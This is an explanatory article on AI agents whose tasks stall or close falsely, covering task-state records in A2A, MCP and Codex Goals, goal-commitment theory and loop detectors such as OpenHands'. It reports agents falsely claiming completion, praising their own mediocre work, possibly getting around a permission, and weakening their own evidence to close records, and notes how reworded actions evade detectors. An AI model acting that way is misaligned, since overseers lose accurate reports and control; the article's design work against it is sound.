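# Stuck and stale tasks in AI agents: detecting work that cannot be closed and escalating it to a human

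## What it means for an agent's task not to close

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses its own steps toward a goal set by a person, such as writing software, filing expenses or moving data between systems. A task closes when the agent stops working on it and the people concerned treat the outcome as settled. Some tasks never close because the agent repeats an action that cannot succeed or waits for an answer that does not come. Others close with the work unfinished because the agent reported success and nobody checked. Older software also hangs and fails without notice, but with agents, the model that does the work usually also reports that it is done.

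### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a basic cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs input from a person. Its example is an agent handling receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent has no information about the cap, it might stop and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before trying again.

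A language model produces only text, so other software, called the harness, has to do the acting. The harness runs the tool calls, stores state and decides whether the model gets another turn. Definitions vary. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory. The broader sense is more useful for discussing unfinished tasks, because the loop and memory together determine whether a task stays open.

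*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

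A turn runs from the user's input to the agent's final message and may contain hundreds of tool calls. The message hands control back to the user, but Bolin notes that it may be only a follow-up question. "I have moved the files", "Which files do you mean?" and "I could not log in" all end a turn. A harness that treats the end of a turn as the end of a task will therefore count questions and failures as finished work.

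Codex resends the conversation to the model with each call, so the prompt grows as the work goes on. The context window limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) one call can handle, counting input and output together. When a long task approaches that limit, the harness can compact the conversation into a shorter version, or clear the window and start a fresh agent with a written handoff. Either way, detail may be lost. No method of trimming is safe because, as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out, it is hard to know in advance which details later turns will need. If the summary omits a refused request, the next turn may start with no trace of the refusal.

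Long tasks therefore need a written record outside the context window. Anthropic's hosted agent service keeps an append-only log of everything that happens in a session, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a much simpler method, in which each new session starts by reading a file of tasks marked done, failed or blocked. A task's recorded status is called its task state. A terminal state, such as completed, failed or cancelled, is one that the system will not leave by itself. Wrongly recording a terminal state does more harm than wrongly recording "working", because nothing then prompts the harness to return to the task.

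### An example: twelve supplier records

In a hypothetical case, a company replacing its purchasing system asks an agent to move 12 supplier records to the new system and get each supplier to confirm its bank details. After two days, the agent has moved records 1 to 9, and those suppliers have confirmed their details. The agent lacks permission to access record 10, and record 11 no longer exists in the old system. The agent has moved record 12, but the supplier has not answered its message. The agent ends its turn by reporting "all done".

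Whether that is true depends on what "done" means, and the task allows a fairly exact answer. For each supplier *i*, let

C(*i*) = [row *i* exists in the new system] ∧ [its fields match the old record] ∧ [supplier *i* has confirmed its bank details]

where ∧ means "and". The goal of the whole task is C(1) ∧ C(2) ∧ … ∧ C(12). Nine of the twelve conditions hold, so the goal does not. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines the success of a single action in this way, as a condition on the state of the world afterwards that holds only if every expected effect is fully there. It follows that a check for the mere existence of a row will pass partial work. In the supplier task such a check would count ten successes, because row 12 exists even though nobody has confirmed the account number in it. The same paper concedes that software cannot infer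 the condition from the action alone. Somebody who knows the business has to write it down, and has to settle, for instance, whether an email from a supplier's sales desk counts as confirmation.

### Seven terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | Meaning | In the supplier task |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Still open and consuming effort or time, but no longer getting closer to the goal | The agent tries to open record 10 every ten minutes, all night |
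| Stale | Said of a task record that has gone too long without an update or no longer matches the world | The list shows supplier 12 as "waiting" a week after the supplier replied to a different address |
| Blocked | Unable to proceed until someone else acts or an outside condition changes | Record 10, until an administrator grants access |
| Infeasible | Not achievable with any action available to the agent, whatever it tries | Record 11 |
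| Unverifiable | Possibly achieved, but with no available check that could confirm it | A supplier confirmed by telephone and nobody logged the call |
| Apparent completion | The agent says or records that the task is done | "All done" |
| Confirmed completion | Evidence independent of the agent's statement shows that the goal holds | Records 1 to 9, with matching rows and the suppliers' replies on file |

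Several of these seven terms can apply at once. "Stuck" means that the task is not progressing, whatever the cause. Record 10 is blocked as soon as the agent runs into the missing permission, but the task as a whole is not stuck while the agent still has other records to move. It becomes stuck once the agent can only retry record 10. Different causes can look alike from outside. When Anthropic ran the model's harness, its session and its working files in a single container (an isolated computing environment), engineers watching an unresponsive session could not tell whether the harness had a bug, network traffic had been lost or the container had gone offline.

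The boundary between blocked and infeasible is less firm than the definitions suggest, since the agent cannot finish either kind of task alone. The difference is whether asking for help, which counts as an action, can make the task possible. The right administrator can open record 10 if the agent asks, but no request will let the agent copy record 11, which no longer exists, so somebody has to change the goal or drop that part of it. If it turned out that an administrator could restore record 11 from a backup, copying it would be blocked rather than infeasible. When an agent judges something impossible, it is therefore making a claim about what it and the people around it can do, and that claim may be wrong.

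Staleness is a property of the record, which can become stale even when the agent did the work correctly. If a colleague deletes row 4 from the new system after the agent has marked it complete, the mark is stale, although it was right when the agent wrote it.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control a simulated household robot, and scores what the agent achieved separately from what it reported. It distinguishes four outcomes: the agent never reaches the goal, reaches it but fails to close, claims a result without support, or correctly reports that it achieved the goal. Its example of failing to close is an agent that turns on a lamp as instructed and then keeps moving about the house. For the supplier task, the claim without support matters most. "All done" is a false success, meaning apparent completion of a task that was not done, even though the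 claim is true for nine of the twelve parts. An unverifiable result, by contrast, may well be true. The supplier who telephoned may have read out the right account number, but the evaluator, meaning the program, model or person that judges whether the goal holds, has nothing to examine.

### Closing too early and persisting too long

An agent can go wrong by closing or abandoning a task too early, or by persisting with it too long. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives formal definitions of what it calls premature termination and termination miss. Premature termination occurs when

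¬goalMet(output_last, endReq(H))

that is, when the output of the last step does not meet (¬ means "not") the end conditions contained in the conversation history H. Termination miss occurs when the agent has produced its final answer and then carries on reasoning or calling tools. The supplier task suggests that this second definition covers only part of the trouble. An agent that tries record 10 all night has not overrun a final answer, because it has none. It persists because the goal is out of its reach. Premature termination, for its part, takes in two acts with very different consequences: claiming that all 12 records are finished, and giving up on supplier 12 after an hour with a note that admits as much.

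The false claim usually does more harm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) points out that a crash, a refusal or a handoff to a person is visible, whereas a false success presents the matter as resolved. Customers believe the problem is fixed while the order stays open and the refund is never paid. After reading "all done", the purchasing department might switch off the old system with record 10 still in it, or pay supplier 12 into an account that the supplier closed last year. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) argues that an honest stall is recoverable but a confident wrong output passed downstream is not. That is too strong here, since a clerk who notices the gap before the next payment run can still repair it. The loss depends on how soon somebody acts on the report.

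An agent that gives up early and leaves an honest note does less harm, but it can still leave a person chasing a supplier who would have replied the next morning. If it hands back every obstacle, it saves its users little work.

Early closing can come from the model itself. An Anthropic engineer's post on harness design reports that some models wrapped up work early as they approached what they took to be their context limit, a habit known as "context anxiety". It also reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when a human would call it mediocre. Context anxiety was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely gone in Opus 4.5, so a safeguard built for one model may be of little use in the next.

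*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) observes that every extra step by a coding agent means another model call over a growing context, which uses more tokens, time and computing, and may break code that already works. Osmani warns that without budgets and hard caps, an agent can get through a week's spending in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that persistence also gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. For example, an agent that keeps working at record 10 might get around the permission in a way the company never meant to allow.

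Stopping at the first plausible result does not solve the problem because, as Cim and colleagues also point out, a coding agent cannot see the tests used to evaluate its patch and has to gather its own evidence. If an agent has moved ten rows, comparing them with the originals is a sensible check, but importing them all again to be safe may create ten duplicates.

Any simple cut-off that reduces futile retries also makes the agent give up on some tasks it could have finished. A limit of three attempts would prevent a night of retries on record 10, but it would also abandon a supplier whose mail server was down for an hour. The agent should instead request access for record 10, ask the manager whether record 11 still matters, and send supplier 12 a reminder and wait. The first two actions are escalations, which pass a decision or an open task to a human along with what that person needs to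 act on it.

### Longer runs in 2026

Most of these errors are easy to correct while a person is watching. The user sees ten rows where there should be twelve and types another instruction. Deng argues that running an agent unattended removes this check, which was how the user knew something had gone wrong.

In 2026 agents began to run for much longer without supervision. Osmani, writing in April, describes agents that make progress over hours, days or weeks, across many context windows. Anthropic found that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. In August a small team at the company set Claude to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic reports that Claude finished in 11 days, working largely autonomously. According to Anthropic's technical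 report, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote none of the mathematics.

That run also had an advantage that most office work lacks, because a proof checker can verify each step automatically. Reid and colleagues make a similar point about software engineering, where programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. They regard it as closer to the exception than the rule. An agent has no comparable way to check whether supplier 12 will answer tomorrow or never.

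## How task records represent unfinished work

An agent that has written to supplier 12 and received no reply has to keep the goal without acting on it, and its harness has to record that it is waiting. Current systems do this with a short list of task states. Around 1990, researchers who studied rational agents gave precise answers to the underlying question of when an agent should keep a goal and when it may abandon it.

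### When an agent may drop a goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, define a persistent goal as one that an agent keeps until it believes either that it has achieved the goal or that it never will. For an agent *x* and a condition *p*:

P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, later *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ [*x* drops the goal only after BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*)]

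GOAL stands for what the agent aims for, BEL for what it believes, ∨ means "or", and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. The agent aims for *p* to become true later, believes that it is not true now, and keeps the goal until it forms one of the two beliefs in the bracket.

For record 10, the locked one, *p* is C(10), its full completion condition. The agent knows that *p* is false, but it keeps the goal because it has no grounds for believing that *p* will always be false. An administrator could grant access tomorrow. However, the definition does not require the agent to keep trying. An agent that asks the administrator for access and then does nothing for two days satisfies the definition just as fully as one that retries all night.

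Cohen and Levesque also define a version that depends on a reason, *q*, and lets the agent drop the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. If *q* is "the company is replacing its purchasing system" and the agent learns that the board has cancelled the replacement, it can stop work on record 10 even if it hasn't moved the record and doesn't think moving it is impossible.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, 1991) describes three commitment strategies for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has carried it out. It would keep both record 10 and record 11 indefinitely, even though record 11 no longer exists. A single-minded agent also drops an intention once it no longer believes success is possible, so it would drop record 11 but keep record 10 for as long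 as it thinks somebody can grant access. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only while the outcome remains one of its goals, so it could drop record 10 if a manager decided to leave that record out of the migration, even if somebody could still grant access.

Single-minded commitment is similar to a persistent goal, but they differ when the agent is unsure whether its goal is possible. Cohen and Levesque's agent must believe the goal is impossible before it gives up, whereas the single-minded agent may give up as soon as it stops believing the goal is possible. Suppose the administrator has ignored three requests and the agent has no belief either way. An agent with a persistent goal keeps record 10 open, while a single-minded agent may abandon it. A prompt that says "stop if the task is impossible" doesn't specify which rule the agent should follow.

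Under all of these definitions, the agent's beliefs determine when it may drop a goal. An agent that wrongly believes it has moved all 12 records may therefore drop the goal without telling anyone. A written task state at least lets other people see what the agent has concluded. Whether they can also see that the conclusion is doubtful depends on which states the system offers and who may set them.

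### Three current state machines

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another, possibly built by a different company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and its Tasks extension covers tool calls that take too long to return a result immediately. Codex Goals is a feature of OpenAI's coding agent that keeps an objective active over many turns. The table lists the state changes each one allows.

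| System | From | To | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A v1.0 (March 2026) | submitted, working | input-required, auth-required | The agent doing the work |
| A2A v1.0 | input-required, auth-required | working | The same agent, once it has what it asked for |
| A2A v1.0 | any of these four | completed, failed, rejected | The agent doing the work |
| A2A v1.0 | any of these four | canceled | The agent doing the work, at the client's request |
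| MCP Tasks (July 2026) | working | input_required | The server that runs the tool |
| MCP Tasks | input_required | working | The server, after the client answers |
| MCP Tasks | working, input_required | completed, failed | The server |
| MCP Tasks | working, input_required | cancelled | The server, if it honours the client's request |
| Codex Goals (mid-2026) | no goal | active | The user, or the model at the user's request |
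| Codex Goals | active | complete, blocked | The model |
| Codex Goals | active | paused | The user, or the harness after an interruption |
| Codex Goals | active | usage-limited, budget-limited | The harness |
| Codex Goals | paused | active | The user |

The Codex rows follow readings of its source code, and OpenAI's own guide differs from them on the blocked state.

### A2A: interrupted and terminal states

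Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The client, which is the program or agent that delegates the work, sees only a task identifier, the states the task passes through, and any messages and files the other agent returns. It cannot see that agent's tools, memory or plan. The list of states therefore limits what the client can learn about unfinished work.

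The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines nine task states, and Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists the same nine in the same words. The table shows eight of them. According to Ghumare, the ninth, "unspecified", exists only because the data format needs a zero value. Input-required and auth-required are interrupted states, meaning the agent has stopped but the task is still open and can resume after a reply.

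An interrupted state also ends the client's wait. By default, a client that sends a message waits for a response until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. If the remote agent needs to know which address to use for supplier 12, it moves the task to input-required, the client's call returns, and the client can ask a person and reply under the same task identifier. If the agent left the task in "working" while it waited for the address, the client's call would not return.

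The nearest state for record 10 is auth-required. Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol advised an agent that needs extra credentials for another system to move the task to this state and describe what it lacks in the status message. The fit is loose because authentication means proving identity, whereas the agent in the supplier task has an account that lacks permission to open the record. An agent could reasonably choose input-required instead and ask for an administrator. Either state keeps the task open and shows that somebody else has to act.

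That information can be lost before it reaches the client. Corti, which sells AI services for healthcare, offers its A2A agents through two interfaces. One reports the auth-required and rejected states unchanged, while the other, a REST interface, converts both to "failed" and adds a descriptive message. A client that reads only the state would treat a task that needs a login as permanently ended. This conversion seems to conflict with the A2A specification, which requires all its interfaces to represent data in functionally equivalent ways.

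Record 11 could end as "rejected". The specification allows an agent to reject a task at the start, or later once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". A2A is unusual in having a terminal state for infeasible work, but that state also covers refusals. An agent that cannot find record 11 and an agent whose rules forbid it to touch bank details would report the same state, and the client would have to read the message to tell them apart.

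A task cannot leave a terminal state such as "completed". A client that sends a further message to a completed task, or tries to cancel it, gets an error. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* explains that this lets clients rely on a finished task and its outputs staying unchanged, and trace each output back to one unit of work. Any follow-up has to be a new task, which can share a context identifier with the old one. For example, if a colleague deletes row 4 from the new system, the task that created the row stays "completed", and the client has to start a new task to restore it.

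Each A2A status includes the time the agent recorded it, which can help identify stale tasks, but a client cannot request only tasks last updated before a given time. The protocol's list operation returns the most recently updated tasks first, and its time filter selects only those updated after a given time. To find tasks that haven't been updated for a week, a client has to page through to the end of the list, though it can shorten the list by requesting only tasks in one state, such as "working".

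### What "completed" means in MCP

An MCP client normally sends a tool call and waits for the answer. With the Tasks extension, the server can reply at once with a task identifier, and the client checks the status at intervals. Vaswani (2026) writes in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that the feature began as an experimental part of the November 2025 specification and became a separate extension in the 28 July 2026 version. An overview on the Model Context Protocol site presents human approval as one use of the extension, in which the task's status changes to `input_required` and the client puts the question to the user.

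Suppose the supplier agent calls an import tool for record 10 as an MCP task, and the old system refuses access. The tool returns a result with `isError` set to true. Vaswani counts this task as completed, but Model Context Protocol's *Enum McpTaskStatus*, a page of the protocol's C# SDK, counts it as failed.

The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, matches Vaswani's account. It reserves "failed" for errors in JSON-RPC, the message format MCP clients and servers use to exchange requests. Such an error means that the request itself broke down. If the tool ran but reported a problem, the server must record "completed" and put the problem in the result. The C# page describes the older design, in which clients call tasks/result, a method the July version removed. Each account is right about its own version, and the refused import's state changed between them. A harness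 that treats every completed task as a success would have noticed the refusal under the old rule but would miss it under the new one.

The newer rule exists because a task is meant to return exactly what the same tool call would have returned without a task, and an ordinary call returns tool errors as results. The rule also separates protocol errors from errors in the work itself. Judging by the specification's own examples, this distinction is less clear in practice. A task is marked "failed" in one example, where a tool hits a rate limit, but "completed" in another, where a tool reports invalid input. Which status a task gets after an error depends partly on how the server's developer chose to report it.

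A client therefore has to check more than the status. "Completed" means that an answer exists, and the isError flag shows whether the tool reported a fault. Neither establishes that record 10 is in the new system with the right fields, because an import tool can write half a row and report no error. MCP tracks the state of a request, which can finish without bringing the goal any closer.

A client's request to cancel a task may not stop the work. The server only has to acknowledge the request, so it may carry on and the task may still end as "completed". Meanwhile, the client may delete everything it stored about the task as soon as it sends the request. If a person cancels the import of record 12 after discovering a wrong account number, and the client then deletes its data, the person could still find the row in the new system the next day.

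Time limits can also make a task's record misleading. A task can have a time-to-live, counted from its creation. Once that time has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and later delete it, even if the only problem was a slow supplier. The July version has no method for listing tasks, so a client that loses an identifier has no standard way to find the task again. The specification therefore advises clients to keep identifiers in durable storage.

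MCP records when a task was last updated, but updates and progress don't always coincide. In Vaswani's demonstration, a server takes about thirty seconds to write a report, and the task's update time stays identical to its creation time until the report is finished. A client that treated the old timestamp as a sign of trouble would be wrong.

### Codex Goals and who may change them

A2A and MCP describe work that crosses from one system to another, while a Codex Goal belongs to a single conversation, or thread, between a user and the coding agent. A Goal lets the harness start another turn by itself when the thread is idle, so the user doesn't have to type "keep going" after each turn. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the feature first appeared in version 0.128.0.

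Accounts from May and June 2026 differ on the states of a Codex Goal. OpenAI's guide lists four: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. According to the guide, the model can start a Goal and mark one complete, but only the user or the system can make other changes. The guide mentions "a blocker that requires user input" among the reasons for stopping, but gives no state for it. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the source code, reproduces a list of six states that adds blocked and usage-limited. It also reproduces the definition of the tool the model uses to update a Goal, which accepts two values, complete and blocked. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, another analysis of the code, lists the same six states, and in its account too the model can report that it is blocked.

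The quoted code is better evidence than a summary would be that the analyst's version had a blocked state, but neither reading identifies that version. OpenAI may have added the state after writing its guide, or may have left it out of the guide for simplicity. Anyone who builds on Goals should check whether the installed release has a blocked state. With only the guide's four states, a Goal stuck on a locked file would have to stay active until the user paused it or the budget ran out.

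The accounts agree on the basic division of authority. The user owns the objective and can pause, resume or clear it. The harness counts tokens and time and enforces the limits, and the model reports on the work. *Codex Source Dive (II)* argues that a long-running task becomes unsafe if the model can freely rewrite its own contract. The restrictions prevent some obvious abuses, such as the model pausing a Goal because the work is tedious or lifting a limit it has reached. The tool for creating Goals comes with an instruction to use it only when the user explicitly asks, and it fails if the thread already has a Goal.

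The model can mark the Goal complete, and this is the power that matters most for false success. OpenAI's guide requires evidence of completion, and the harness's prompt tells the model to check before claiming it, but the model is checking its own work. Having the user decide instead would bring back the supervision that Goals are meant to avoid.

The harness does avoid marking a Goal as complete just because its budget ran out. If a Goal asks for response times below 120 milliseconds and the budget runs out when they are at 130, the state becomes budget-limited. *Codex Source Dive (II)* uses this case to explain that reaching the limit stops the work but does not show that the objective was met. Budget-limited refers to the tokens set aside for this Goal, while usage-limited refers to a wider limit on the user's use of the system. A person deciding what to do next needs to know which limit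 was reached, because a larger budget for the Goal will not help a user who has reached the wider limit.

The stored record holds the objective (up to 4,000 characters), the state, an optional token budget, the tokens and seconds used so far, and the times of creation and last update. It has no field for a reason, so when the model marks a Goal blocked, a person must look for the explanation in the conversation. The token and time totals measure effort, and they rise just as fast when the agent is repeating steps without making progress.

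### Named endings in loop design

Users who write their own instructions for repeated agent runs also have to choose which states to use. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls these instructions a loop specification, a reusable document that specifies what starts the work, what the goal is, how to check it, when to stop and what to remember. He proposes five terminal states: success, no-op (the agent looked and found nothing to do), blocked, stalled (several rounds passed without progress) and exhausted (the budget ran out). An error or a spent budget never counts as success.

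Macedo also classified by hand the 50 loops in a public catalogue, the Loop Library, and found that 74 per cent name their terminal states. Macedo did not run the loops, so the figure does not show how often an agent stops in the state its instructions call for. People who contribute to a published catalogue probably also take more care over stopping than the average user does.

Macedo's list makes distinctions that A2A and MCP lack. Under either protocol, a run that found nothing to do would normally end as "completed", and only the message could show that there had been no work. A nightly job that checks for new supplier records and reports "completed" every time could be working well, or it could have been searching an empty folder since March. Macedo also treats "blocked" as an end state, while A2A treats a task that needs input as interrupted. This makes little difference for a loop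 that runs again every night, but for record 10, somebody has to remember to restart the work once the administrator grants access.

### Done but unconfirmed

None of the statuses in these lists fits supplier 12. The agent has moved the row and sent the message, but nobody has confirmed the bank details. In A2A, the agent would have to choose among three statuses, none of them accurate. "Working" means that the agent is actively processing the task, which it is not. "Input-required" means that the agent needs something from the client, but the answer has to come from the supplier. "Completed" means that the task finished successfully, and the agent cannot change that status later. The agent would face the same problem with MCP's five statuses.

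*Life of a Task* leaves the client to decide whether a result is acceptable and to track successive versions of a result outside the protocol. The client therefore has no standard place to record its judgement, and the protocol does not distinguish a task that the client has checked from one that nobody has opened.

One workaround is for an agent to hold its finished work in input-required until the client approves it, which is how the MCP overview describes approval steps. This works when the client or its user can confirm the work, but it puts tasks that only need a signature in the same queue as tasks that cannot continue without help. Another option is to split the job in two, so that "move row 12" can close while "obtain confirmation from supplier 12" stays open. The second task then stays in "working" for a week, although nobody is working on it. Both protocols also allow free text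 alongside the state, and A2A allows extensions and extra data fields. One company's software could write "awaiting confirmation" there, but another company's software would have no agreed way to read it.

There are good reasons for the gap. A general protocol cannot define what counts as confirmation in a particular business, and a "confirmed" state would mean little if the agent could set it itself. Whoever delegates the work therefore needs their own record, and should treat the protocol's state as one entry in it.

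### A minimal task record

Seven fields are enough to distinguish the 12 supplier records: the goal, the evidence required, the state, the reason for that state, the owner, the last real progress and the next review. OpenAI's guide advises users to put the first two in the text of a Goal, as the outcome and the "verification surface". The verification surface is the test, report or other material that proves the outcome. A2A and MCP have fields for the state and optional text for the reason. None of the three systems has a standard field for an owner or a review date.

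The table shows the record for four of the suppliers at the end of the second day. C(*i*) is again the three-part condition for supplier *i*.

| Field | Record 4 | Record 10 | Record 11 | Record 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | C(4) | C(10) | C(11), unless the manager drops it | C(12) |
| Evidence required | Field-by-field match and the supplier's reply on file | As for record 4 | As for record 4, or the manager's written decision to leave it out | As for record 4, with the reply from the supplier's registered address |
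| State | Confirmed complete | Blocked | Infeasible | Moved, awaiting confirmation |
| Reason | Fields match; supplier replied | The agent's account may not open the record | The old system no longer holds the record | No answer to the message sent on day 2 |
| Owner | Purchasing clerk | System administrator | Purchasing manager | The agent |
| Last real progress | Day 1, 15:10: supplier confirmed | None | None | Day 2, 10:40: row matched |
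| Next review | The day before the old system closes | Day 3, 09:00 | Day 3, 09:00 | Day 4, 09:00: send a reminder |

The "last real progress" field records the most recent moment at which some part of C(*i*) went from false to true. A looser definition would turn it into another "last updated" field. Under this one, forty attempts to open record 10 leave the entry at "none". The definition suits tasks whose conditions divide into parts, but it works less well for a bug search, where an afternoon spent ruling out three causes is progress even though no test has started to pass.

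The owner is whoever has to act next, and should be someone the company can assign work to. Everyone is waiting for Supplier 12, but the company cannot assign the supplier a task, so the agent owns the record and has to send the reminder. The administrator owns record 10 from the moment the agent asks for access. If the owner field still showed the agent, a manager reading the list would assume the agent was working on it.

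A review date matters most for records with no activity, because no event will bring them to anyone's attention. Record 4 is complete, but it has a review date too because its entry can still go stale. A check is useful only before the company switches off the old system.

The agent can fill in most of this table, but it should not be able to edit the goal or the evidence required, for the same reason that Codex keeps the model from changing its own limits. If the agent can weaken the evidence for record 12 to "message sent", it can honestly close the record while the purchasing department still has an unconfirmed account number. Under the original terms, the agent could still enter a false state, but it would have to point to a reply from the supplier, and the clerk can check the file for it.

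## Detecting loops, stalls and silence

A "last real progress" field is useful only if a person or a program checks when it last changed. The field can stop changing while the agent is still calling tools, or because a worker has gone silent, such as a background program that has printed nothing for an hour. In the first case the checker can review the agent's many recent actions, but in the second it has only the time since the worker's last signal.

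### The OpenHands stuck detector

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, detects when an agent is busy but making no progress by applying fixed rules to the steps since the user's last message. This detector is on by default. The thresholds in the table come from the project's undated guide. The last column is based on an older version of the OpenHands code, which may differ from the current one.

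| Pattern | Threshold in the guide | Test in the older code |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 or more times | The last four actions match, and so do the last four results |
| Same action, errors | 3 or more times | The last three actions match and all three results are errors, though not necessarily the same error |
| Monologue | 3 or more messages | The agent's last three messages are identical, with no tool result between them |
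| Alternation | 6 or more cycles | Two action-result pairs alternate over the last six steps |
| Context-window errors | No number given | The harness has shortened the conversation ten times in a row, with nothing else in between |

The two columns seem inconsistent about alternation, since six steps make only three two-step cycles. The guide may use "cycle" to mean a single step.

When a pattern matches, the detector can halt the run. The OpenHands developer reference lists "stuck" as a terminal status, alongside "finished" and "error". Developers can change every threshold except the one for context-window errors.

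The three rules that compare actions with results fit into a few lines of pseudocode, based on the older code:

```
check(steps):     # step 1 is the newest; each step is an (action, result) pair
    if actions 1-4 are equal and results 1-4 are equal:
        return "same action, same result"
    if actions 1-3 are equal and results 1-3 are all errors:
        return "same action, errors"
    if steps 1, 3, 5 are equal and steps 2, 4, 6 are equal:
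        return "alternation"
    return "no pattern"
```

The table below applies this check after each step of an invented trace from the supplier task.

| Step | Action | Result | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for record 11 | No match | No pattern |
| 2 | List all records | 1 to 10, and 12 | No pattern |
| 3 | Search for record 11 | No match | No pattern |
| 4 | List all records | 1 to 10, and 12 | No pattern |
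| 5 | Open record 10 | Error: access denied | No pattern |
| 6 | Open record 10 | Error: access denied | No pattern |
| 7 | Open record 10 | Error: access denied | Same action, errors |

By step 4 the agent has gone back and forth twice over record 11, which is too few times for the alternation rule. If it had continued, the rule would have matched at step 6. Instead it moves on to record 10, and the third refusal triggers the error rule.

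The rules don't depend on the time between steps, so an agent that tries record 10 every ten minutes would stop after 20 minutes rather than continue all night. But if the old system returns the refusal as ordinary text rather than as an error, only the rule for identical results applies, which takes a fourth attempt to trigger.

### Polling and rewording

Suppose the agent checks once an hour whether supplier 12 has replied. Each check runs the same command and returns "no new messages", so the fourth check triggers the first rule, even though the agent is right to keep checking. This ends the run with the status "stuck", so the agent is no longer running when the reply arrives in the fifth hour.

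The older code would also raise a false alarm when the results do change. For shell commands, it compares the command and its exit code (a number showing whether the command succeeded) and ignores the output. If an agent checks on an import four times and reads 20, 40, 60 and then 80 per cent, the code would treat all four results as identical.

*DeLoop* (2026), a paper that uses repeated actions to train agents, has a definition that avoids this second mistake. It gives each step *t* a signature

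x(*t*) = (κ(a(*t*)), o(*t*))

where a(*t*) is the tool call, o(*t*) is the result, and κ removes differences in formatting. A step is a repeat if its signature matches that of any earlier step. In one example, a small model asks three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it has found, so the tool returns the same coordinates each time. Under this definition the import is not a loop, because the percentage changes. The hourly mail check still is. So is a test that fails in the same way before and after an edit, even though the agent has learned that the edit did not help.

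Some developers make exceptions for waiting and harmless repetition. CleverThis' *session pattern checks* ignore commands that only pause, treat a turn awaiting a tool's result as active, and treat a session as healthy when the signals conflict. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, which is off by default, lets a developer define which calls count as the same for each tool. The developer can also set it to observe a tool that repeats harmlessly instead of blocking it.

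Rewording causes the opposite error, a missed loop. An agent may search for "supplier 11", then "supplier no. 11", then "vendor eleven", and find nothing each time. No two actions are equal, so none of the rules applies. In OpenHands, even an unchanged command may go undetected, because the comparison includes the thought the model writes with each action. Two identical commands would count as different if one came with "Let me try again" and the other with "One more attempt". OpenRouter acknowledges similar gaps, including calls that contain a new timestamp each time. *The cognitive companion* (2026) argues that rule-based detectors cannot capture loops in reasoning when the wording varies.

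Detectors also differ in how they treat other calls made between repeats. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts only consecutive identical calls, so one different call resets the count. OpenRouter's count does not reset when the agent uses other tools. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) stores a short fingerprint of each of the last 20 calls and detects a loop within three repetitions. An agent that reads its notes between attempts on record 10 would evade the first detector but probably not the other two.

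The harm from a false alarm depends on what the harness does next. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that analyses DNA sequencing data and sometimes repeats a tool call after finishing a step. When this happens, the harness sends a message that tells it to summarise. The message appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases, while a cap on calls ended the other two. In a simulation, a client built to ignore the message kept looping until it reached the cap, however many times the harness sent the message.

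Those few cases come from a single system, but they suggest that a reminder is worth trying before a halt. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* sends a reminder after five identical calls, and OpenRouter can pass the next turn to a stronger model. An unnecessary halt can lose the whole task, while a reminder adds only one message.

### Measuring progress

A detector can also check whether the agent's actions have changed anything. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)*, made for agents that operate a computer through its screen, computes a short code from each screenshot and flags a long series of identical codes. In its example, the harness nudges the model at a count of 8 and aborts the run at 15. This check can catch an agent that keeps clicking in different places on a frozen window, because the screen stays the same even though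 the actions differ. A visible clock could defeat the check by making each screenshot slightly different.

A more direct measure for the supplier task is the number of conditions that hold. Each of the twelve suppliers has three conditions, and 29 of the 36 hold at the end of the second day. Retrying record 10 cannot raise that count, but the count also stays at 29 while the agent waits for supplier 12, so it has to be read together with the reason and the next review date in the task record.

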